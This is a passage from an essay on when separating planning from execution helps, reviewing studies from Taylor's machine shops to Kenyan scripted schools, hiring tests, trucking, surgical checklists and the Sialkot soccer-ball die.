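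Rasul and Rogger (2013), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, also found that autonomy was associated with better results, but their design was weaker. They collected independent engineering assessments of 4,700 projects run by 63 organizations in the Nigerian civil service, then surveyed how the organizations managed their staff. Where bureaucrats' autonomy was one standard deviation higher, completion rates were 18 per cent higher. Incentive and monitoring practices were associated with lower completion rates.

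The engineers' assessments are a strength because officials can't improve them by overrating their own work. But nobody assigned autonomy at random. Ministers may leave an organization alone because it delivers its projects and send inspectors to one that doesn't. Monitoring would then be correlated with unfinished projects even if it helped. Rasul and Rogger described these results as associations in the version they published in 2018. The Pakistani result makes it more plausible that autonomy caused some of the difference in Nigeria, though buying supplies is much simpler than finishing a construction project.

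### Autonomy for Indian state companies

In 1997 the Indian government let the boards of profitable state-owned companies make several large decisions that had previously needed approval from a committee that included officials from the responsible ministry. A company qualified if it had made a profit for three years running and had a positive net worth. Once it had applied and received the status, its board only had to notify the government before investing within a limit, changing its training and retirement schemes or starting a small joint venture.

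Kala (2024), in *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, followed 165 of these companies from 1992 to 2009. Because ministries may have chosen the most promising companies for autonomy, she grouped companies by whether they already met the criteria before the programme began, not by whether they received autonomy. She then compared how the 89 that met the criteria and the 76 that didn't changed after 1996. Three-quarters of the 89 eventually received autonomy. Before the programme, the two groups had been on similar paths, after allowing for trends in their industries.

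In the companies that had qualified, value added rose by about 5.4 billion rupees a year, compared with an average of 9.6 billion across the sample. It roughly doubled over 13 years from its level before the programme. But the companies' inputs also grew, with capital up about 90 per cent and the wage bill up about 83 per cent from their earlier levels.

Kala found no improvement in productivity. Her estimate was negative but so imprecise that the data fit anything from a large fall to a modest rise. Markups, the gap between prices and costs, rose by about half. Since value added is sales minus the cost of materials, power and fuel, some of the increase in value added may have come from customers paying more for the same goods. The companies also became much less likely to be building housing for their employees, a goal the government valued more than managers did.

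So managers used their freedom to build bigger companies with higher margins. We would expect this if managers and the government wanted different things, as in Dessein's model, on which Kala based hers. It is weaker evidence that managers knew better than the ministry how to run a plant, because better decisions should eventually raise productivity. Gunasekar and Sarkar (2019, *Does Autonomy Matter in State Owned Enterprises?*) did find that autonomy was associated with significantly higher profitability and efficiency in Indian state companies. They used data from companies' performance contracts, and the two results may differ because the studies measured autonomy and efficiency differently.

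Kala tested the role of conflicting aims by separating companies that had paid a dividend in every profitable year from those that had sometimes kept the money. The government preferred dividends and managers preferred to reinvest, so she took consistent dividends as a sign of greater conflict. Value added rose by 6.8 billion rupees in the high-conflict companies and 3.6 billion in the others. But the high-conflict companies were nearly twice as large, and as a share of each group's average value added, the gains were nearly the same, at 55 and 52 per cent. The wage bill differed more, rising by 72 per cent of the average in one group and 9 per cent in the other. Eligible companies with high conflict were also more likely to take up the programme, which would make their gains look larger even if autonomy had the same effect on every company that received it.

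She ruled out several other explanations. Government ownership and the turnover of directors didn't change, and eligible companies that never received autonomy saw no gains. Her results changed little when she dropped the companies closest to the profit threshold, which might have lobbied over the rules. She couldn't tell which of the new powers mattered most, or how the same freedom would have affected companies that were losing money.

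As a safeguard, companies were supposed to appoint at least three independent directors before they used their autonomy. In 2003, six years into the programme, only 11 per cent of the state companies that reported on their boards had even one.

### Tools that move decisions up or down

In Garicano's model, workers make more decisions themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire, and managers make more of them when communication is easier. Computers make both easier, so their effect on who decides should depend on what firms use them for. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, using data on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Unlike most such studies, theirs measured the autonomy of both production workers and plant managers.

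Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's information on orders, stocks and production. Production workers had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing. Each manager also supervised more people where firms used either kind of tool. Both workers and plant managers had less autonomy where firms had data networks, which make it easier to ask someone higher up.

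A firm may buy software to suit the structure it already has. To address this, the researchers used differences in telecommunications costs between countries, which came from regulation and not from any one firm's choices, and the results held up. This is reasonable evidence on communication tools, though other differences between countries with cheap and expensive telephone lines could also explain the results.

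More recent software may give headquarters more control. Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian studied predictive analytics, which uses past data to forecast demand or breakdowns, for example, in more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants. According to the Kenan Institute's summary, *Increased use of predictive analytics is re-shaping the factory floor*, plants became more efficient and decision-making became more centralized. Headquarters delegated less to local managers and took more control over what data the plants collected. Targets became more accurate, and bonuses, promotions and dismissals depended more closely on measured performance.

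This result may differ from the one for enterprise resource planning because the two tools inform different people. Enterprise resource planning gives a plant manager some of what headquarters knows, such as orders elsewhere, while analytics uses the plant's records to give headquarters some of what the manager knows. Acemoglu and his co-authors' argument implies the same result, because a headquarters that can learn about the plant from data needs the manager less. The association could also have arisen if firms that were already centralizing bought analytics to help them do it. As with Taylor's time cards, analytics can use only what somebody records.

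Evidence on AI is thinner, and some of it concerns the opposite question of which firms adopt the technology. *More than plug and play* (2026) finds that among British firms with several sites, those that left product development to local teams were significantly more likely to adopt AI, even after allowing for how systematically they were managed. The suggested reason is that head office can judge an investment in robots on clear financial criteria, whereas finding a good use for AI requires knowledge of the particular business process. This applies Hayek's argument to AI, but it is a hypothesis about a correlation, and firms that like to experiment may both decentralize and adopt AI early. The finding also doesn't show where decisions move after a firm adopts AI, or whether the firm does better.

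### Where decentralization helped

| Study and setting | Whose authority | Result | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues: procurement in Pakistan | Procurement officers | More autonomy cut prices by 9%, and by more where monitors delayed approvals | Strong: an experiment |
| Kala: Indian state companies | Company boards | Autonomy raised value added and markups, with no detectable gain in productivity | Fairly strong: a government rule determined who qualified |
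| Aghion and colleagues: firms in the Great Recession | Local managers | Decentralized firms did better in the hardest-hit sectors | Moderate: structure came before the shock, but firms had chosen it |
| Ichniowski and colleagues: steel finishing lines | Line workers | Full sets of new practices raised productivity, single ones did not | Moderate: very similar lines, but companies chose the practices |
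| Bloom, Garicano and colleagues: American and European manufacturers | Workers and plant managers | More autonomy with information tools, less with communication tools | Moderate: supported by differences in telecom costs |
| Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen: manufacturers in 12 countries | Plant managers | More delegation where trust was higher | Moderate on trust, weak on performance |
| Acemoglu and colleagues: French and British firms | Managers | More delegation near the frontier, in varied environments and in young firms | Weak: correlations |
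| Rasul and Rogger: Nigerian civil service | Bureaucrats | Completion rates 18% higher with more autonomy | Weak: correlations |
| Kenan Institute: American plants using analytics | Local managers | Efficiency rose and delegation fell | Weak: correlations |
| *More than plug and play*: British firms with several sites | Product development teams | More AI adoption where teams were decentralized | Weak: correlations |

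Decentralization helped most clearly where waiting for approval was the problem, as with the Pakistani monitors, and where conditions had changed too fast for headquarters to keep up, as in the recession. Both problems arise when the person who decides is distant from the person who does the work. In the recession, the problem seems to have been mainly that headquarters lacked information, while in Pakistan the approver's own motives were part of the cause.

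Where the two sides wanted different things, as in India, autonomy mostly changed whose aims the organization served. The Indian government had wanted these companies to depend less on its money, and its loans to them did fall, but customers faced higher markups and employees got fewer new houses.

On the shop floor, greater discretion helped when companies combined it with training, job security and incentive pay. None of these studies measured the effect of giving line workers more control over their methods while keeping their pay and training the same. The second coal-face comparison by Trist and colleagues came closer, and the gain was small. That comparison of two teams may be more relevant than the survey of 4,000 firms for deciding how much of the method to leave to a worker.

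## Where strict separation has worked

If workers sometimes gain so little from choosing their own methods, taking that choice away might do little harm in some jobs, or even some good. Metal cutting, scripted teaching, hiring, trucking and surgery help show which jobs these are.

### Planners who knew more than the workers

Taylor's strongest case was a company of about 300 men that had built the same machine for ten to fifteen years. He said he could more than double its output with the same men and machines. The superintendent called this boasting but chose a lathe for a trial. A first-class mechanic had run it for ten or twelve years. Taylor's team recorded the mechanic's times, then used slide rules to set new speeds and feeds. By Taylor's figures, the lathe then finished the same kinds of part between two and a half and nine times as fast. He also reported that output per man and per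 machine more than doubled across the works within three years.

The slide rules came from experiments that began at Midvale in 1880 and continued, with interruptions, for about 26 years. Taylor had expected them to take six months. His teams recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, cut more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips, and spent an estimated $150,000 to $200,000. The hardest part was holding eleven variables constant while changing the twelfth.

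A machinist could hardly have learned the same things from experience. One of Taylor's formulas is

*V = 90 / T^(1/8)*

where *V* is the cutting speed and *T* is how long the tool has to last before somebody regrinds it. A tool that has to last only 20 minutes can cut about 1.2 times as fast as one that has to last 90, because (90/20)^(1/8) is about 1.2. But the right speed for very soft steel is 100 times the right speed for the hardest metal. If a machinist's castings vary in hardness, that variation will easily hide a 20 per cent effect. Taylor's team could find it because they experimented on steel of uniform quality. Their results also stayed useful for years, unlike Hayek's facts of time and place.

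The lathe trial is weaker evidence than the experiments. Taylor's team also changed the lathe's pulleys and reshaped its tools, which the mechanic may have had no authority to do. He was probably on piecework, like the rest of the shop, so by Taylor's own account of soldiering he had a reason to work slowly. A fairer test would have given him the improved lathe, the slide rule and a secure piece rate, and let him choose the speed.

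Hiring offers better evidence that planners can know more than the people on the spot. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside company developed a test by comparing applicants' answers with their later job performance, then used it to rate each new applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers couldn't change the rating, but they could overrule it. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25 per cent longer. Longer stays mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were spent in paid training.

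To find out whether managers were right to overrule the test, Hoffman and colleagues calculated an exception rate. They counted every pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant over the higher-rated one, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was chosen over three greens, so there are three exceptions. Hiring both reds and a yellow would have made 19, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 3/19, or 16 per cent. The average exception rate was 22 per cent.

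Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, even when choosing from similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, the opposite should have happened. Some firms also recorded output per hour, and there the researchers found no sign that overruling the test brought in more productive workers.

Nobody assigned discretion at random, though. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned him down would seem to have ignored the test. The result also doesn't show whether managers misjudged applicants or favoured people they liked. Limiting exceptions could help a firm in either case, but better information would help only with the misjudgements. Some exceptions may have been good, so a limit might work better than a ban.

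### Scripts and supervision in Kenyan schools

Bridge International Academies, which ran more than 400 low-fee private schools in Kenya, separated planning from teaching much more strictly. Its central staff, some in the United States, wrote lessons that teachers read from tablets. The scripts specified what teachers should say and when they should walk around the room, praise a pupil or erase the blackboard. Head teachers, following their own scripts, checked on teachers twice a day and observed one full lesson a day. New teachers got ten days of training, and only 23 per cent of primary teachers had a teaching certificate when Bridge hired them.

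Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues (2022), in *Can Education be Standardized?*, measured the results using a lottery in which more than 25,000 children entered for 10,000 scholarships. Winning raised primary pupils' test scores by 0.29 standard deviations. But many winners never enrolled and some losers did, so winning raised the chance of attending Bridge by only 35 percentage points. Dividing 0.29 by 0.35 puts the effect of attending at about 0.8 standard deviations, assuming the scholarship affected scores only by getting children into Bridge.

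This is a very large effect. In two years at Bridge, primary pupils learned what would have taken 2.89 years at other, mostly public schools, and pre-primary pupils learned what would have taken 3.48 years. Weaker pupils gained more than stronger ones, and pupils gained about as much from inexperienced teachers as from experienced ones. Pupils also did better on questions that needed more than recall, and in a test of creativity they thought of as many uses for a spoon as other children did. Critics had feared that scripts would encourage memorizing and discourage creativity.

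The lottery shows that Bridge's whole package worked, but not how much the scripts contributed. Primary pupils at Bridge had a school day about 35 minutes longer, were much more likely to have lessons on Saturdays, and reported that their teachers were absent less often. Primary classes averaged 20 pupils, compared with 34 in public schools, although Gray-Lobe and colleagues estimated that class size explained less than a fifth of the effect.

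The alternative was also poor. Earlier researchers who visited Kenyan schools unannounced found that teachers were absent from class 47 per cent of the time and that only 40 per cent of primary teachers knew the minimum needed to teach. The scripts could help with the lack of knowledge, an information problem, and daily checks could help with the absences, which are at least partly a motivation problem. A country whose teachers come to class and know their subject would gain less from either.

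Other objections concern Bridge's treatment of teachers and pupils. Its teachers worked longer hours than public school teachers for between a fifth and a third of the pay. Civil society groups and Kenya's teachers' union campaigned against it, and parents complained to the World Bank's investment arm after a live wire next to a school killed one pupil and injured another. Bridge has since closed 293 of its 405 Kenyan schools, and its parent company now mostly sells services to governments. Several of the study's funders had ties to investors in Bridge, though none of the researchers took money from the company.

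### One dispatcher and many trucks

Truck drivers can be badly placed to plan their own work, even if they know their trucks and the road very well. A truck that carries a full load one way needs another load for the trip back, and few shippers have goods going in both directions. Dispatchers spend the day asking shippers what they need moved, then match those loads to trucks that are about to come free. A driver on the road can't easily do this, and a company driver can't swap an assigned load for a better one.

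Dispatchers can plan more accurately when the driver's job is simple. Fleet managers and dispatchers told Baker and Hubbard (*Make Versus Buy in Trucking*) that they could predict how long a delivery would take to within half an hour if the driver only drove, but only to within two or three hours if he also unloaded and sorted the goods. Giving drivers simple jobs therefore keeps trucks busier, but customers then have to handle the goods themselves.

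On-board computers spread through American trucking in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some only helped companies monitor drivers, while others also showed dispatchers where a truck was and let them talk to the driver. Using surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997, Baker and Hubbard found that monitoring led shippers to use their own trucks more, because they could give drivers more complicated jobs and still check how they spent their time. They also found that location and communication features led shippers to hire outside carriers more, because those carriers' dispatchers were better at finding loads.

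A companion paper, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2000), found that fewer drivers owned their trucks once computers could monitor the drivers, especially on long hauls. Company drivers have less reason to look after a truck because they don't own it, and the computers motivated them to drive better. The main results concern who owned the trucks, so they support central dispatch only indirectly.

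### A few fixed steps in an operation

Surgeons know far more about the patient on the table than any distant planner, so nobody tries to plan a whole operation from outside. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist fixes only 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in time and counting the sponges. Choosing these items required only knowing which simple steps busy people forget, not knowing more about surgery than surgeons do.

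*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients in eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced a checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. But the study had no comparison group, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

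The results in Ontario were much less impressive. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to 20 per cent in the odds of death, so the checklist may have helped somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have halved deaths.

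Ontario's hospitals started with lower death rates and may already have been doing most of what the checklist required. They also reported very high compliance, but a planner who sees only completed checklists can't tell whether a team did the checks, such as counting the sponges, or only filled in the form.

### What the workers could still decide

The slide rule is a fixed method for finding the right speed, so a machinist who meets a harder forging can immediately work out a new speed. The instruction card is a fixed plan because it gives a speed the planner has already worked out.

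Bridge's scripts were mostly fixed plans, and the hiring test was a fixed method, but dispatchers kept revising their plan as loads came in. Planning can therefore be separate from execution even when the plan isn't finished in advance, if the planner hears about changes quickly enough.

Most of these workers could also depart from the plan. Hiring managers could overrule the test, surgical teams decided how to operate, and drivers had to cope with traffic and weather. Bridge teachers were supposed to follow their scripts, but in a survey that a teachers' union helped to run, 52 per cent said they always did, and a third said they followed them only "from time to time". Part of Bridge's success may have come from lessons in which teachers used their own judgement. The evidence is weakest for the machinist, who had the least freedom.

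The right to stop is harder to compare. The surgical checklist includes a pause before the first cut, when a nurse can raise a doubt. A Bridge teacher could presumably pause to help a confused class, but Gray-Lobe and colleagues didn't measure how often teachers did.

### Conditions that make separation cheap

Separating planning from execution causes fewer information problems when the work varies little, because the same plan will suit most cases. It also causes fewer when the planner can observe the state of the work and gets feedback quickly. Having one plan is more useful when parts of the work depend on each other or errors do serious damage, but neither condition makes the plan correct. The plan can be better than the worker's own choice only if the planner also knows more about the decision than the worker does.

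| | Variety in what the planner fixed | Can the planner see the state of the work? | Feedback to the planner | Interdependence | Cost of an error | Does the planner know more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cutting | Low | Mostly, but hardness varies | Minutes | Moderate | A spoiled part or tool | Yes, about cutting speeds |
| Bridge schools | Moderate | Partly | Daily checks, and tests up to seven times a year | Low | Lost learning | Often, compared with new teachers |
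| Hiring test | Low | Partly, from a questionnaire | Months | Low | Wasted training | Yes, about who will stay |
| Truck dispatch | Low for simple hauls | Yes, with the right computers | Within the day | High | An empty trip | Yes, about other loads |
| Surgical checklist | Low | Only from the forms | Slow | High within the team | Possibly death | Only about common omissions |

Low variety is the condition that comes closest to holding in every case, but it describes only the steps the planner fixed, not the whole job. Surgical patients differ enormously, for example, but every surgical team should count its sponges. A planner can therefore look for the parts of a varied job that stay the same, plan those, and leave the rest to the worker.

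Strict separation doesn't seem to require interdependent tasks, since one teacher's lesson has little effect on the lesson next door. Interdependence matters most in trucking, where the dispatcher's main advantage is knowing about other loads. Taylor's clerks had the same advantage over the machinist in deciding the order of jobs.

Fast feedback helps only if somebody uses it to improve the plan or the work. Bridge used its test results to revise lessons. Taylor's associates measured the output of women inspecting steel balls for bicycles as often as once an hour, and sent a teacher to anyone who fell behind. Taylor reported that 35 women then did the work of 120, with two-thirds greater accuracy. But he gave most of the credit to selecting women with quick perception, so better planning may have contributed much less.

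Even under good conditions, separation can greatly reduce workers' motivation. Taylor admitted that many workmen, if left to themselves, would mostly ignore their written instructions, so he wanted bosses on the floor. Bridge needed daily checks for similar reasons. A planner who is right about the method may still have to pay for a lot of supervision.

### Routine work is easier to measure

These cases probably make separation look better than it is, because routine work is easier to plan from a distance and easier to measure. Hoffman and colleagues could study hiring so closely because each employee worked alone on essentially one task. Taylor chose a shop that had made the same machine for years. Gray-Lobe and colleagues noted that counting and recognizing letters are arguably easier to script than more advanced skills, and easier to test. Bridge's effect on test scores was largest in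 the youngest classes, where these skills matter most.

Suppose separation would help in 90 of 100 routine jobs and 20 of 100 irregular ones, or 55 per cent overall. If researchers can measure results in 80 of the routine jobs but only 10 of the irregular ones, they will find, on average, that separation helped in 74 of those 90 jobs, or 82 per cent. Even if every measurement were accurate, they would overestimate how often separation helps, because the data would include few irregular jobs like those in Burns and Stalker's electronics firms.

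Measurement can also miss costs within a single job. A trucking company can easily count the miles its trucks travel loaded, but its records won't show the hours customers spend unloading.

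## Which costs came from motivation and which from information

Most of the cases so far mix motivation and information. On the conventional coal face, better pay might have made the men more careful about how they left it for the next shift, but a group that finished early would still have had to wait.

We can separate the causes by imagining a worker who is perfectly willing, honest and tireless, with everything else unchanged. Any cost that remains is an information cost. We can also keep the ordinary worker but imagine a planner who knows everything the worker knows about the job. Missing local knowledge can't be the cause of any cost that remains in that case.

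The delay caused by the hard patch in the forging is an information cost. A willing machinist would still have to wait for a new card, but a planner who knew about the patch would have put the right speed on the first one. The fall in output at Midvale in 1893, when the works removed the differential rate, was a motivation cost. Willing machinists would have gone on making ten forgings a day, and the planners already knew that ten was possible.

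Some costs arise only when the worker is unwilling and the planner is uninformed, so fixing either problem removes them. Others partly remain even with a willing worker and an informed planner. For example, a planner with too many questions to answer still runs out of time.

The tests have two weaknesses. If the imaginary planner knew everything the worker knows, he would also know how hard the worker was trying and could pay him exactly for his effort. Most shirking would then look like an information problem, so the imaginary planner should know the work but not the worker's effort. The second weakness is that the planner may be unwilling even when the worker is perfectly willing. In Pakistan, a willing procurement officer would still have waited for a monitor who delayed his requests, partly for the monitor's own reasons.

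### Slow working

Taylor thought soldiering had two sources. One, which he called natural soldiering, was the ordinary wish to take it easy. He timed an energetic workman who walked to and from work at three or four miles an hour but slowed to about one mile an hour on the job whenever his wheelbarrow was empty, so as not to do more than a lazy neighbour on the same pay. The foreman knew about this, but said that although he could keep the men from sitting down, nobody could make them hurry. Since the foreman's knowledge didn't help, this cost came from motivation.

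In systematic soldiering, men deliberately worked slowly to hide from their employers how fast they could work. According to Taylor, practically every employer had a fixed idea of what each class of worker should earn in a day. Suppose that figure is $2.50 and a forging pays 50 cents. A machinist who makes ten a day earns $5 until his employer notices and cuts the price to 25 cents. He then has to make ten for the money he used to get for five. Fear of such a cut is his only reason to hide his speed, and he can hide it only from a planner who doesn't already know it.

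But Taylor's own fight at Midvale suggests that a well-informed boss doesn't end the conflict. He had run a lathe there and produced more than the other machinists, so he knew they were holding back. As gang boss he dismissed men or lowered their wages, cut piece prices and trained newcomers. The men broke their machines and blamed him for overstraining the equipment, until he made them pay towards the repairs. After about three years, output had risen substantially and in many cases doubled. When workmen who were his friends asked whether they should produce more for their own good, he admitted that in their place he would fight it too.

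The sociologist Donald Roy found much the same behaviour sixty years later, when he operated a drill in an American machine shop for almost a year and recorded his output and pay. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) describes two ways of working slowly. On well-paid jobs, men kept their earnings to about $1.25 an hour because they expected managers to cut the price per piece if they earned more. On badly paid jobs, where even hard work would barely earn more than the guaranteed 85 cents an hour, they worked slowly and accepted the guaranteed pay.

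The quota depended on managers not knowing how fast the jobs could be done. Most of the slacking on badly paid jobs would have continued even if they had known, because the men had nothing to gain from hurrying. Roy's evidence comes from one shop, but he had the advantage of being one of the men managers were trying to get this information from.

### The stopwatch at Watertown

In *Principles*, published in 1911, Taylor wrote that there had never been a strike among the men working under his system. That August, moulders walked out of the foundry at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts that was introducing the system, after managers dismissed a moulder who refused to be timed with a stopwatch. Their petition called the practice "humiliating" and "un-American in principle". The strikers returned to work after about a week, but a congressional committee investigated, and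 from 1915 Congress barred the army from paying for stopwatch studies or bonuses based on them.

At Watertown, the stopwatch was meant to overcome soldiering, but it created a new motivation cost before the moulders had worked for long to the new task times. They may have been defending their dignity, as the petition suggests, or expecting a faster pace and lower prices to follow. Either way, a planner who gathers information by watching people can lose some of their cooperation, which he may need to learn what the stopwatch doesn't record.

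### Boredom and quitting

The best-known figures on quitting come from Ford's Highland Park factory in Detroit, where planners had divided the work into very small, repetitive jobs. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1987) reports that annual turnover there was 370 per cent in 1913. At that rate, a company has to hire 370 people a year to keep 100 jobs filled. In January 1914 Ford began paying five dollars a day, roughly double what most of its workers had earned. Turnover fell to 54 per cent that year and 16 per cent the next.

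The jobs hadn't become any more interesting, so higher pay could keep people in dull work. A weak labour market in 1914 probably helped keep them there too. Boredom is clearly a motivation cost, because a tireless worker wouldn't quit over it and a planner couldn't make the job less dull just by knowing every detail of it. But quitting also depends on pay, pace and what other employers offer, so the figures can't show how much of the quitting boredom caused.

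Separation also makes each departure cheaper. A company loses little when someone leaves a job that takes a day to learn, whereas a skilled machinist takes years of experience with him. Narrow jobs can therefore be profitable even when turnover is very high.

### Effort under visible control

Control can also lower effort among people who would otherwise have worked willingly. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received twice the amount given. The principal could leave the choice to the agent or impose a small minimum.

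Agents gave 17.5 points on average when the principal imposed a minimum of 10, and 23 when the principal didn't, even though selfish agents give nothing unless forced. Each point was doubled for the principal, who therefore received about 35 points with control and 46 without. Many agents said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A higher minimum did less harm overall, because it forced selfish agents to give more.

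The principal had nothing to learn from the agent in this game, so the loss came purely from motivation. But later results are less clear. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), and classes its outcome as mixed. The replication largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that they were usually too small to cancel out its benefits. Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for such costs outside the laboratory.

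The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. In an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay, 693 American workers extracted details from photographs of lacrosse matches for a flat fee. Some then learned they would lose the fee for the next 20 pictures if they marked more than eight as unreadable. This rule couldn't stop anyone from shirking, because a worker could still type in false details, but it lowered output by 5.5 per cent on average. Output fell by 8.7 per cent among workers who had spent more time on the first set of pictures, and didn't fall among the others. It fell by 20.5 per cent on the hardest third of the pictures and didn't change significantly on the easiest third.

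If that pattern is general, Taylor's system should have lost little effort to resentment on simple, repetitive jobs and more on difficult ones. Managers who judged the rule by how workers handled the easy cases could miss the loss. The pattern also suggests that Aghion and Tirole were right to treat effort as depending on who decides, though the size of the effect seems to vary a good deal.

### Taking part in a change

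*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), by Lester Coch and John French, describes one of the first experiments on giving workers a say in their jobs. They ran it at the Harwood pyjama factory in Virginia, where Coch was personnel manager. Harwood often made small changes to its workers' jobs and set a new piece rate each time. After a change, experienced workers took longer to get back to standard output than beginners took to reach it. Coch and French concluded that the trouble was mainly motivation, since experienced workers should have had less to learn.

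They then compared groups that had different amounts of say in a change. Standard output was 60 units an hour.

| Who took part in planning the change | Workers | Output afterwards | Quit within 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, though managers explained the change | 18 | Stayed near 50 units | 17% |
| Representatives of the group | 13 | 61 units within two weeks | None |
| Everyone (two groups) | 15 | About 14% above the old level | None |

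A few months later, the remaining members of the first group changed jobs again, this time with everyone taking part. They soon passed their old output, so the earlier failure wasn't because they were difficult people.

The experiment still doesn't separate the two causes. Workers who took part made many suggestions, which may have improved the method, but they also helped set the piece rates, which may have convinced them that the rates were fair. Bartlem and Locke made a similar argument in a 1981 critique. The groups were also tiny and did different jobs. French and two colleagues tested participation again in a Norwegian shoe factory, in a study published in 1960. It made no difference to output, but the workers there had less say over things that affected production.

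Larger studies suggest a modest link between autonomy and output. *Integrating Motivational, Social, and Contextual Work Design Features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) combined 259 studies of job design. Autonomy had a correlation of about 0.17 with objective measures of performance and almost 0.5 with job satisfaction. Squaring these figures shows that autonomy was associated with about 3 per cent of the variation in performance and nearly a quarter of the variation in satisfaction. Some of the link with performance may exist because managers gave more autonomy to people who were already good at their jobs. The correlations also don't show whether any extra output came from effort or from better use of what workers knew.

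### The die that cutters resisted

An experiment in Sialkot, Pakistan, comes closer to separating the causes. The city makes about 40 per cent of the world's soccer balls. Workers cut the panels for a ball, 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, by pressing a metal die onto sheets of artificial leather. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, who report the experiment in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2014), invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. They conservatively estimate that it lowered total costs by about 1 per cent, in an industry where profit margins averaged 8 per cent.

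In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected it to catch on quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The die did work, since one of the city's largest firms, which hadn't received a free one, had bought 32.

Firms that hadn't adopted the die most often said that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90 per cent of firms paid a pure piece rate, so cutters would lose wages while they learned to use the new die, which slowed them down at first. The owner would keep the savings on material. At some firms, workers apparently misled the owner about how useful the die was. The firm that bought 32 dies instead paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

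In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups. In one group, they offered a cutter and a printer at each firm about a month's wages if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. They reminded the other group of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. Each group included 13 firms that hadn't yet adopted the die. Five of the 13 in the bonus group then adopted it, and none of the 13 in the other group did. If the bonus offer had made no difference, the chance of all five adopters being in the bonus group would have been about 2 per cent.

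The bonuses came to $270 per firm. The die would have saved a typical firm that much in less than three weeks, so owners could have paid the bonuses themselves. Atkin and colleagues couldn't tell whether owners hadn't thought of this or had doubted the die and decided that changing the pay wasn't worth the trouble. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary from a research network on poverty, adds that worker and manager skill, firm size and ball quality didn't explain which firms adopted the die.

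The numbers are small, and the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to owners in the bonus group, so the money may not account for the whole effect. Some refusals may also have been sensible. Atkin and colleagues called the die's benefits "arguably unambiguous" in their 2014 draft, but in the 2017 published version they claimed clear benefits only for nearly all firms.

This case, like systematic soldiering, involves both motivation and information. An honest and willing cutter would have told the owner that the die worked, and an owner who knew as much as the cutter could have raised the piece rate and insisted on using it. The owner lacked information because the cutter's pay gave the cutter a reason to withhold it. A planner can deal with hidden knowledge by removing the reason to hide it, as the bonus did, or by getting it another way, such as with a stopwatch. A better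 reporting form won't help while the person filling it in would lose by telling the truth.

### Braverman's explanation

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, thought employers separated planning from execution to gain control over workers. The discussion so far has assumed they did it to raise output. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that a craftsman who alone knows how to do a job can bargain for good pay and a reasonable pace. Once managers have the method in writing, they can hire someone cheaper and replace anyone who objects. The book started a long dispute among sociologists, known as the labour process debate.

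Taylor's own words give Braverman some support. He called traditional knowledge "the principal asset or possession of every tradesman", but wanted managers to collect it, partly so that shops could use cheaper men.

If Braverman was right, a company might prefer separation even when it lowers output. Suppose skilled men produce goods worth $100 a day and can bargain for $60, leaving the owner $40. Under separation they produce only $95 worth, but they are easy to replace and get $45, leaving the owner $50. So the fact that employers adopted separation doesn't prove that it was efficient.

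Critics have objected to Braverman's history more than to this logic. David Noble, a historian of automation, thought Braverman was too pessimistic about how far employers had subdued workers, and described cases of successful resistance. Other historians found in archives that the Taylor Society, where Taylor's followers met, was far more liberal than Braverman implied and even had a few Marxist members. Nelson's evidence that few of Taylor's clients tried to replace their skilled workers' expertise is probably the most damaging, because Braverman relied heavily on Taylor's own writings. Michael Burawoy, who worked at the same company thirty years after Roy, found that workers treated beating the piece rate as a game. He thought the game won their cooperation, which Braverman's account of control had left out.

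Bargaining power is therefore a better explanation of part of what Taylor wanted than of what most factories did. This explanation is hard to test directly, because skilled men's pay would also have fallen if a tool like the slide rule had made their skill less necessary.

### The costs sorted by cause

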